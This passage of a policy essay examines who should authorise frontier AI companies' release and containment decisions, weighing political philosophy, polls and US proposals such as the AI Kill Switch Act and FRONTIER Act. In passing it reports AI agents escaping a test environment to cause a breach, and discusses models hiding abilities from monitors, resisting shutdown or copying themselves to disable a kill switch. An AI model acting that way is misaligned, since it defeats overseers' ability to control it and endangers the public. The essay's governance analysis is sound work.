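Goodin concedes that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable for now given how little people empathise with strangers. No electorate could include everyone at risk, either. Future generations have a great deal to lose if somebody loses control of AI, but the most anyone can do is appoint guardians to speak for them, as parents speak for young children.

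In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005) doubt that being affected by a decision is enough to give someone a vote on it. If it were, they point out, anyone who buys petrol could take part in the decisions of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. They distinguish two models of accountability: participation, in which the people affected by a decision judge the decision-maker, and delegation, in which the people who entrusted the decision-maker with power do.

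Voters in a democracy both choose a government and live under its laws. At an AI company, shareholders and trustees appoint the board, but a hospital bears the consequences of an attack. Under the delegation model, Anthropic could satisfy everyone who gave it power and still owe the hospital nothing. Grant and Keohane warn against relying on that model alone, because companies never needed the public to delegate anything to them.

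*Defining the demos* suggests another way to protect outsiders, by limiting what a group may do to them. It rejects the idea that everyone affected must have a vote. An individual is free to run her own life but not to injure her neighbours, and similar limits could apply to a group. On this view, the hospital has a claim against anyone who exposes it to an attack, but it is not entitled to a vote on the model's release.

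The argument for democratic control makes the questionable assumption that a company governs people by putting them at risk. Lazar's case for authorisation concerns the power to govern, which he defines as the power to settle, implement and enforce the norms that determine how an institution works. OpenAI does something like this when it decides which security researchers may ask its models for a working attack, and Lazar includes ChatGPT's refusals among the decisions he wants companies to explain. But a company whose AI agents might escape endangers people without governing them, just as a factory that might explode endangers its neighbours. That is a different complaint and may need a different remedy.

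The third premise is therefore too strong. People at serious risk are entitled to enforceable limits set by an institution that answers to them, but this does not entitle them to approve every release. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker and how many flaws it will help defenders repair. The public still has the most important decision, which is how much added risk of attack to accept in return for those repairs. That is a value judgement, and a developer's should count for no more than anyone else's.

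### Why knowing more is not enough

A company might answer the fourth premise by pointing out that nobody understands its models better than its own staff. The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring a right to rule from this kind of knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy". In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Patients let doctors decide a great deal, but Estlund observes that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

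Estlund argues that if a reasonable person can doubt that the supposed experts are the right ones to trust, their expertise cannot justify making that person obey. He does not think authority requires everyone's agreement, because he excludes crazy or vicious objections, such as a demand to rule over another race.

Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy?* considers John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. It grants that education helps people to rule well but replies that the educated may share biases that cancel out the benefit. The paper is not about AI companies, but its reply applies easily to them. Anthropic's engineers know far more about its models than the public does, but many of them own shares in the company. Someone who distrusts their judgement because of those shares may be mistaken but is not unreasonable.

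Other philosophers allow expertise a larger role. *Estlund on Epistocracy* contends that Estlund's argument does not rule out every form of rule by the knowledgeable. *Authority and Expertise* accepts an expert's authority if it makes up for other people's unreliability and obeying the expert does not leave them with very similar problems. AI companies have trouble meeting the second condition, because most people cannot tell whether a model is safe and cannot easily tell whether its developer is trustworthy. Independent evaluators could reduce that difficulty, but only if the public has a reason to trust them.

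### Have legislatures already given permission?

The companies have a better answer to the fourth premise. California's legislature required developers to write their own safety frameworks after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill. Congress could have banned frontier training but has not. A company that obeys the law can therefore claim that elected officials considered the question and left these decisions to the company.

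This is partly right, at least for decisions that legislators knew they were leaving to the companies. But Lazar argues that authorisation, like consent, has to be informed and public, and that people must be able to withdraw it. He imagines a town that selects 100 litter constables by a secret lottery and keeps no record. When a constable orders a resident to pick up rubbish, the resident cannot tell whether the constable is genuine. Lazar concludes that the town tried and failed to give its constables authority.

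A legislature can hardly have approved the use of a model it did not know existed, such as an internal model its developer never announced. The same applies to a decision to carry on after an alarm if no public rule specifies who may make it. The companies have some authorisation to run their businesses and draft their frameworks, but probably no one has authorised them to decide how much danger the public should face.

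Lazar thinks people who govern owe the whole political community explanations that let a reasonably competent citizen judge whether they are using their power properly. These explanations don't have to include a technical account of the model or cover every decision. OpenAI could explain who let the June evaluation continue, and under what rule, without publishing how its agents later got out. If an explanation would reveal a real secret, he thinks companies should give it to elected representatives in a secure setting, as armed forces should for sensitive operations.

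### The case for leaving the decisions with the companies

Defenders of private control can accept all of this and still think that requiring public permission would be worse. Chemical companies and airlines expose strangers to risk without a public vote, but they obey the general law and pay for the damage they cause. If every new risk needed public permission, there would be fewer new medicines and machines.

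However, these industries are poor examples of companies deciding alone. Julie Guirado, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, wrote in Persuasion (2026) that cars, aviation, drugs and nuclear energy all operate under systems of accountability that did not stop innovation. A drug company cannot declare its own product safe and start selling it. Still, the comparison shows that public authority can work through general rules, without a public vote on each flight. This fits the weaker version of the third premise well.

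The argument from ownership is stronger. Anthropic owned Mythos Preview, nobody else had a right to use it, and withholding it was the cautious choice. It would be perverse to require a company to get public approval before acting cautiously. Democratic control should therefore limit the dangers developers may create, but leave them free to stop, delay or restrict a model.

But ownership does not settle whether Anthropic should have built the model, or how well it had to guard it. Guirado complains that the company made both decisions itself and then expected the public to be grateful. She goes too far in claiming that no independent body evaluated the model, since outside groups did test it. But none of those groups could have stopped the project. She also reports that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos within weeks of the announcement.

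Markets, lawsuits and bad publicity also discipline companies. Guirado credits liability with helping to put seat belts and airbags in cars. Grant and Keohane agree that firms answer to customers and investors, particularly firms with a famous brand to protect. But they see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a company profits at outsiders' expense. They also note that accountability always works after the event, though fear of punishment may prevent some abuses. That may be too late if the harm can't be undone.

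Liability has a further weakness. It is a good deterrent for a breach that costs $2 million but a poor one for a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion releases a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the shareholders can lose at most $2 trillion, so their expected loss is only $20 billion. If the release will earn them more than that, they gain by going ahead, while other people bear the remaining $180 billion of expected damage.

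Elected bodies do not have to make every decision themselves. A legislature can decide what level of danger is unacceptable and leave specialists to work out which models exceed it. In what Grant and Keohane call the trustee model, officials use their own judgement and answer afterwards for whether they served the purpose of their office. Delegation is useful because legislatures are often slow and ill-informed, as their critics say. By the time Congress had agreed on a rule for test environments, developers might well have moved on to another kind of test.

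Legislators' ignorance of AI would matter more if it were extreme. Estlund compares democracy to a jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong because trials tend to get things right. He thinks that a coin flip, even a fair one, would not have the same authority. If legislators understood AI so badly that their decisions were no better than chance, his theory would give them little authority over it. Jason Brennan goes further in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, claiming that citizens have a right to competent rule, even if that means restricting who can vote. But a demand for competence also counts against the companies. In the past year, OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after an alarm, and Anthropic discovered that some of its bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months.

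Perhaps the best reason to hesitate is that state control could concentrate power further. The government already controls the police and the army, and the June export order shows how abruptly one official can cut off a model. Elected leaders may also be less cautious than the companies. According to Austin, President Trump warned frontier developers that the government could use its "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against them if they slowed down.

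Lazar's framework gives a partial reply, because it separates who has a right to exercise power from how they exercise it. An elected president may have that right and still use it improperly, by acting without clear rules or without giving people a fair chance to object. So moving a decision from Anthropic's board to the White House does not by itself make it legitimate. But a president could ignore these requirements, which is a reason to prefer a public power to stop dangerous projects, with courts able to review its use, over a power to run them or to make a reluctant company go faster.

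### Two open letters

In July 2026 the AI industry argued over similar questions in public. On 24 July, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other technology companies and organisations released a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", to support wider use of models that institutions can download and modify. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026). The signatories wanted policymakers to expand access to computing, fund datasets and testing tools, and avoid restrictions that might slow development.

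Four days after that letter appeared, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed another, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to help create international tools for slowing development if it began to move beyond human control. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that OpenAI signed the first letter, and that Altman said its researchers had helped to shape the second.

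The table lists the main positions and who would decide under each. The last column is an inference from what each side proposed.

| Who | Main worry | Preferred answer | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guirado, in Persuasion | One company deciding alone | Independent tests before release; liability for foreseeable harm | Government sets the rules |
| Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | Development beyond human control | International tools for slowing it | Governments |
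| Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta | A few gatekeepers controlling AI | Wide access to powerful AI | Whoever has the model |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Dangerous abilities spreading too fast | Mandatory safety tests; tighter controls on chips | Government sets the minimum |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI | Both dangers | Open models, with an emergency brake | Government holds the brake |
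| Truthout | Private ownership and corporate power | Real power for workers and the public | Workers and the public |

Supporters of open weights rightly argue that downloadable models make users less dependent on a few companies. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack on its systems, it finished the investigation with a downloadable model that no company could take away. But distributing a model widely does not give anyone the authority to put others at risk. A stranger who strips out its safeguards has no more right to endanger a hospital than OpenAI has, and will be harder for the hospital to sue.

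Publishing weights also takes a choice away from future voters. If a government concludes next year that a closed model is too dangerous, it can order the company to switch it off, but it cannot recall thousands of copies of an open model. Open weights therefore reduce the power of a few companies partly by putting the model beyond democratic control as well. That loss of control may be acceptable for weaker models, but publishing weights is a poor way to make decisions about the most dangerous ones more democratic.

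The employees came closer to addressing the question of authority, since they wanted governments to be able to slow the whole industry. Truthout still worries that the employees' approach would make the few frontier companies indispensable, because the government would need them to define the dangers and write the rules. It argues that both letters take private ownership for granted and leave out the question of whether the public may refuse the technology altogether.

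That is a fair description of what the letters omit, but ownership may matter less than Truthout suggests. For containment, it matters more whether anyone outside the organisation can block its decisions. Airlines are mostly private, but regulators can still ground their planes. A state-owned AI laboratory could be just as secretive as Anthropic, particularly if it worked for the armed forces.

### What polls can show

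Austin cites two polls of Americans as evidence that the present arrangement lacks public support. In a Wall Street Journal poll, 57 per cent favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

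The figure of 86 per cent is remarkable because the question included a downside and support came from across the political spectrum. It does not show who people wanted to set the standards, or whether they would accept other downsides, such as falling behind China. The result on pausing is harder to interpret. As Austin describes it, the proposal covered both AI development and data centres, and people may oppose data centres because of noise or electricity bills. More people also supported the pause than supported immediate federal regulation. If the same people answered both questions, at least 6 per cent wanted a pause without wanting immediate regulation, and it is unclear who they thought would enforce it.

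Polls like these make it difficult to claim that Americans have quietly accepted the companies' judgement. But answering a survey does not authorise anyone to act, because respondents do not appoint anyone to an office with duties, and they cannot withdraw their answers when things change. If 86 per cent of Americans had told a pollster in April that they wanted Mythos Preview, Anthropic would still not have gained the right to endanger the other 14 per cent.

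Officials who ignore a poll are not necessarily acting undemocratically, though Austin implies they are when she contrasts their preferences with the will of the people. Trustees, in Grant and Keohane's sense, may defy public opinion for a time if they can defend their decision and can lose office for it. Estlund goes further and thinks an arrangement can have authority without anyone's actual consent if it would be wrong to refuse consent, as he believes it would be for a decent jury system. Whether an arrangement for controlling AI deserves that kind of acceptance depends on how fair and competent it is, which polls asking whether people like it can't measure.

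### People with no vote in the United States

Both polls left out most of the people at risk. The five leading developers are American, and Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population. Even if Congress took complete control of containment, the argument from unconsented risk would still apply to nearly everyone outside the United States.

Democratic control in one country can even make outsiders worse off. Grant and Keohane warn that democratic states are biased against noncitizens, since officials answer to their own voters. The June order, which was aimed at foreign nationals, is an example. Australia's parliament could question an OpenAI executive about the Medicare breach, but it could not vote out the officials who oversee OpenAI in the United States.

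Goodin's worldwide electorate would solve this in principle. Grant and Keohane argue that no global public exists to form one, because no law defines who would belong and very few people follow world politics closely or think of themselves as members of such a public. They wrote in 2005, but nothing in the events of 2026 suggests that a global vote on frontier models is any closer.

Dependence on foreign technology adds to the problem. Sharma and Monalisa, writing from India, point out that universities and researchers helped lay the foundations of modern AI, and that many now need private companies' permission to use the best models and computers. Governments increasingly exercise their authority through systems that private companies built. A country that depends on a foreign company's systems may hesitate to punish the company for an escape if it could withdraw its services in response.

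This gives open weights a stronger appeal abroad than in the United States. A ministry in Nairobi can download a model, adapt it to local languages and keep using it whatever the US government or the developer decides. Truthout accepts that benefit but notes that workers across the Global South label data and check answers for these systems, often under constant monitoring, and that releasing the weights gives them no say in the systems. The ministry also has to defend itself against anyone else who downloads the model and misuses it.

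If people at risk are entitled to limits that somebody else enforces, rather than to a vote on each model, then a person in Sydney needs someone with the power to insist on those limits for her, not a ballot in an American election. Her own government is the obvious candidate. But a government that does not answer to its people represents them badly, and Grant and Keohane observe that poor countries are generally less democratic than rich ones. The people with the least influence over American companies therefore often have the least influence over the governments that would have to act for them.

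## What would make the companies answerable to the public?

The people a frontier model puts at risk need someone outside the company who can set and enforce limits. By early December 2026, legislators, researchers and the companies themselves had proposed half a dozen ways to arrange this in the United States, but Congress had enacted none. Most of the proposals would let an outsider examine the facts, but far fewer would let anyone reverse a company's decision.

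### A power to switch models off

The narrowest proposal deals with emergencies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off particular users, or shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. Officials would check that the company had obeyed and send Congress a report.

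A covered incident is one in which a model interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, pursues a goal that nobody intended, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

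The bill specifies who decides in an emergency and who can reverse the decision, which are the first and fourth accountability questions. It also requires the officials to explain their decisions to Congress, whereas Congress had to ask about the June export order afterwards.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that made it famous. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The bill covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the test ended once the agents got out, since the bill defines red-teaming as work in a "controlled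 environment". But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court might have to settle the point.

The revenue threshold could create another gap. A company is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a single model, a new one would have earned nothing the year before, and the law would not cover it when its behaviour was least familiar. The department could fix this when it updates the definitions, which it must do within 90 days.

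A shutdown would also disrupt businesses that depend on the model, a problem raised in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The bill would require the department to consider moving their operations to a backup or an earlier version, but this would work only if the customer had prepared one.

The strongest objection is that the order may come too late. The Secretary can act only after an incident, and a switch works only on computers the company controls. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that a capable model might copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch. The fines are also modest for companies of this size. A company that defied an emergency order would be fined up to $20 million a day, which Anthropic earned in less than three hours at its third-quarter rate. The government could also go to court.

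At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted it passed before the new Congress took office on 3 January. The Republican Brett Guthrie also supported a shutdown requirement, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. If Congress adjourns without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

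### A test that cannot stop a release

Testing before release would involve the government earlier. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines one such plan line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. OpenAI published the plan, its blueprint for a federal framework, on 2 June. The blueprint would require CAISI to test the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards. The developer would publish the findings and its response.

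However, CAISI could not block the release. If it missed its deadline because it had too few staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan calls this arrangement "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". The arrangement would answer the third question, who can examine the facts, and the published response would give the public some reasons. But nobody could reverse the decision, and more models would reach the public untested as CAISI became busier. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a short extension instead of automatic permission.

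An earlier House draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times what it has now. Khan expects the main expenses to be specialist staff and secure facilities for classified work, since testing a model takes much less computing than training one. Many of those specialists would come from the companies they would examine, so CAISI would need conflict-of-interest rules, which the blueprint does not propose.

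A tester with a veto would need better tests than anyone has. Khan notes that no accepted method exists for measuring loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. A poor test could therefore lead an official to block a useful model or approve a dangerous one. The blueprint would have CAISI develop the methods with the companies, which would give the companies a chance to influence what counts as dangerous. Khan would let industry contribute but leave the final wording to the public body.

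Eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic published one that would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that failed, as an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. The two leading developers therefore disagree on the most important point, whether the government should have a veto, and Congress need not assume that the whole industry would reject one.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that in September OpenAI asked Congress for "pre-deployment evaluation gates", among other rules. The request was set out in a blueprint, not a bill. If the gates work as the blueprint described, they could delay a release but not prevent one.

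### The FRONTIER Act

The most complete bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. A top OpenAI executive endorsed its plan to require outside safety reviews of AI companies' technology, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The bill would impose more duties on larger developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Large developers would publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and undergo an annual audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation". A new Commerce Department official would license these organisations, which could see unredacted records at any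 time.

The verifier would judge whether the company's protections were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the company could then go to court.

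This is the only proposal here that answers all four questions for the riskiest decisions. It also covers models that were never offered for sale, such as Anthropic's Model 2, and lets the government act before anyone is hurt. Unlike the state laws, it would require companies to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was injured.

The bill would also restrain officials by making its emergency procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Another export order like the one in June would be harder to defend, although officials could still claim a different reason, such as diversion to a foreign army.

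Under the bill, the company would hire its own verifier, and a verifier that wanted to keep its client would have a reason to be lenient. Licensing should exclude the least competent verifiers, and Congress's audit office would report each year on verifiers' independence. A deeper problem is that the bill leaves a private firm to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, which is a value judgement.

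The strongest objection to the bill is that, as introduced, it would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risk. Its sponsors were targeting laws in California, New York and Illinois. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases. Some of the federal rules could take 180 days to write. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections in their earlier draft, so an employee could lose her job for reporting an incident.

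Industry groups want one national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the trade group's economist that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure depends on the group's assumptions and covers AI laws of every kind. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports the argument of the group's president, Matt Schruers, that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses. This is a fair point about AI law in general, but it has little force here because few small businesses train frontier models.

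On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stronger laws, but the new text had not appeared by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Losing his support could make a presidential veto harder to override. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, also expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

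### An industry body like FINRA

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded mainly by their fees. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments.

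An AI version of FINRA could hire experts at industry salaries and revise its standards much faster than Congress can. It could answer all four questions in its own rules. But FINRA's authority comes from the law. Without compulsory membership and oversight by a public agency, an AI body would resemble the Frontier Model Forum with a larger budget, and a developer that disliked a ruling could leave.

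The strongest objection is that the industry would judge itself. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm dominates it. With five leading developers, nearly every rule would help or hurt an identifiable rival, and five competitors agreeing on when to release products might also break antitrust law. An AI body that covered only public releases could also miss internal use. FINRA and its predecessor had a similar gap when they examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business outside FINRA's jurisdiction. Hassabis's proposal is not a bill, and no statute gives an AI industry body powers like FINRA's.

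### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues at RAND drew on seven American compliance schemes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to rate four ways of getting AI developers to improve their security. Three are compliance schemes and the fourth is voluntary cooperation. The ratings are RAND's judgements, since nobody has tried the schemes on frontier developers.

| Approach | Who checks | What happens to a company that fails | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
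|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards the government enforces | Government inspectors and auditors | Penalties, then suspension of operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the government | Outside assessors | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Loss of the certificate, with public notice | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
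| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody, under any formal scheme | Nothing formal | Low | Low | Low |

The first approach best answers the third and fourth questions, though its cost could discourage innovation and keep out small firms. The second depends on how much a developer values the government as a customer. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, and the company still later listed on the stock market at a value of about $2 trillion, so the threat of losing federal business may not be enough. The third is close to Hassabis's idea, but it has no equivalent of the law that makes stockbrokers join FINRA.

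RAND's four designs cover security, but not who may use an AI model or how dangerous it may be. A company could protect its model's weights perfectly and still give access to the wrong people. The designs date from 2025 and are not bills, but a law could combine them with rules on release.

### A council chosen by lottery

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has proposed a citizens' council, similar to a jury, whose members are chosen at random. Organisers of such councils usually adjust the selection to reflect the population's age, sex and region. They pay members to hear evidence, question experts and make recommendations.

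A council would be well suited to deciding how much danger the public should accept in return for a model's benefits, which experts cannot settle. Companies would have to explain their reasons to people who owe them nothing. But a council can reverse a decision only if a law gives it that power, and most such councils only advise. A council would cost little compared with training a model. Secrecy would be a bigger problem than cost if members needed to see classified tests, so a council might do better to set general principles than to review each release.

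The council's size would also matter. If 60 per cent of the public opposed a certain level of risk, a purely random council of 25 would still start with a majority on the other side about 15 per cent of the time. With 99 members, that would fall to about 2 per cent. Discussion might then change members' minds in either direction, and whoever chose the witnesses could influence the result.

The strongest objection to Frazier's council is that voters would not elect its members and could not remove them. This objection is serious if the council's decisions are final, but much less so if an elected legislature has to respond to them. Like Hassabis's body, the council is a proposal, and neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act would create it.

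Ordinary people can handle a technical subject if they have time. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to pause riskier genetic research and appointed a board of residents to study it. After several months the board recommended letting the research proceed with extra precautions, and the city made the rules binding on private laboratories too.

### Outsiders on biosafety committees

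The same controversy gave outsiders a lasting role inside research institutions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 for work that combines genetic material from different sources. An institution that takes NIH money for such work must have a biosafety committee of at least five people. At least two must have no other connection with the institution, to represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. A local public health official would be a typical choice.

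Those two members read the same proposals as the scientists and have the same vote. The committee decides how strictly a laboratory must contain an experiment, and researchers cannot begin the riskier kinds of work without its approval. NIH can suspend an institution's funding if it breaks the rules. But the institution picks the outside members, and they cannot block a project by themselves.

It is hard to say how well this has worked, because no study can show how many accidents the outside members prevented. The evidence suggests that the committees have not always been diligent. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked committees across the country for their minutes. It reported that some rarely or never met and that others would not release their records.

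In 2007 the group's requests for documents revealed that Texas A&M University had not told federal authorities that a researcher had been infected with *Brucella*, a dangerous bacterium. The government suspended the university's work with such organisms, and the university later paid $1 million. Access to records brought the case to light, which outside seats on a committee had not done. Since June 2025 NIH has required institutions to post their committees' minutes online, which should make it easier to spot a committee that never meets.

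Frontier developers could copy parts of this arrangement. Outsiders on these committees take part in decisions involving dangerous and confidential information, which weakens the argument that only employees can. A comparable committee at OpenAI might have asked why agents were running with so little monitoring.

But NIH's power comes from its grants, and the leading AI companies do not depend on them, so Congress would have to pass a law requiring the committees. Local representation also suits AI badly. A germ that escapes from a laboratory threatens people nearby first, but an AI agent in California can enter a network in Sydney, so two local residents could not represent everyone at risk. A laboratory also submits a fairly definite plan, whereas an AI company may retrain its model before a committee that meets monthly can approve it.

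### Fifty partners

Suppose a company finds that its newest model can break into well-protected computer systems, and decides to give it to fifty partners of its choosing so that they can repair their software first. Nothing has gone wrong yet. The table shows what each proposal would add in this case. The rows for the industry body, the citizens' council and the biosafety model assume that Congress gives them a legal role.

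| Proposal | Who would decide | Who would be told | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company | Nobody | Nobody with power to act before an incident |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The company | CAISI and the public, if the test applies | CAISI, by recommendation |
| Anthropic's framework | The company, unless the government blocks it | Government testers, if the test applies | The government |
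| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The company, unless the Commerce Secretary suspends the model | Its verifier; the public, through a report | The verifier, by referral; the Commerce Secretary |
| FINRA-style body | The company, within the body's rules | The industry body | The body and the agency above it |
| RAND: enforced standards | The company; the government on security | The regulator | The regulator, on security only |
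| RAND: the other three | The company | Government buyers, a certifier or nobody | Buyers or certifiers, by withholding approval |
| Citizens' council | The company, unless the advice is binding | The council | The council |
| Biosafety-style committee | The committee, including its outside members | The committee; the public, through minutes | Any member, by voting against |

The test may not apply to a limited release, because OpenAI's blueprint calls for it before "public release". A company could say that fifty partners are not the public. It could then add another hundred, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, without clearly triggering the test. A law would need to say how many outside users count as a public release, or require the test before anyone outside the company uses the model.

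Now suppose that two months later an employee of one partner uses the model to attack a bank and causes $120 million of damage. This exceeds the damage threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, so Homeland Security might be able to act if the bill covers a new model and treats deliberate misuse as conduct the developer did not intend. The FRONTIER Act also grants emergency powers, but the damage is far below the $1 billion it counts as catastrophic, so the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model only by finding that something much worse was imminent.

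No proposal clearly gives a say to organisations that the company left out. A hospital refused access could not demand a reason under either bill, because both concern whether a model is too dangerous, while the decision about access also determines who gets protected first. Congress could require developers to publish their criteria, give refused applicants written reasons and allow an appeal to somebody outside the company. The reviewer would only have to check whether the company had applied its criteria evenly, which would not require testing the model. Detailed reasons might help a criminal write a better application, so the company could share some of them only with the reviewer.

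Any review would also shorten the defenders' head start. Anthropic expected competitors to catch up with Mythos in six to twelve months, so a 30-day review would use as much as a sixth of that time, and a 45-day suspension as much as a quarter. For a release like this one, it would be sensible to let partners start scanning their own software while officials examined the riskier uses, such as simulated attacks on other organisations' systems.
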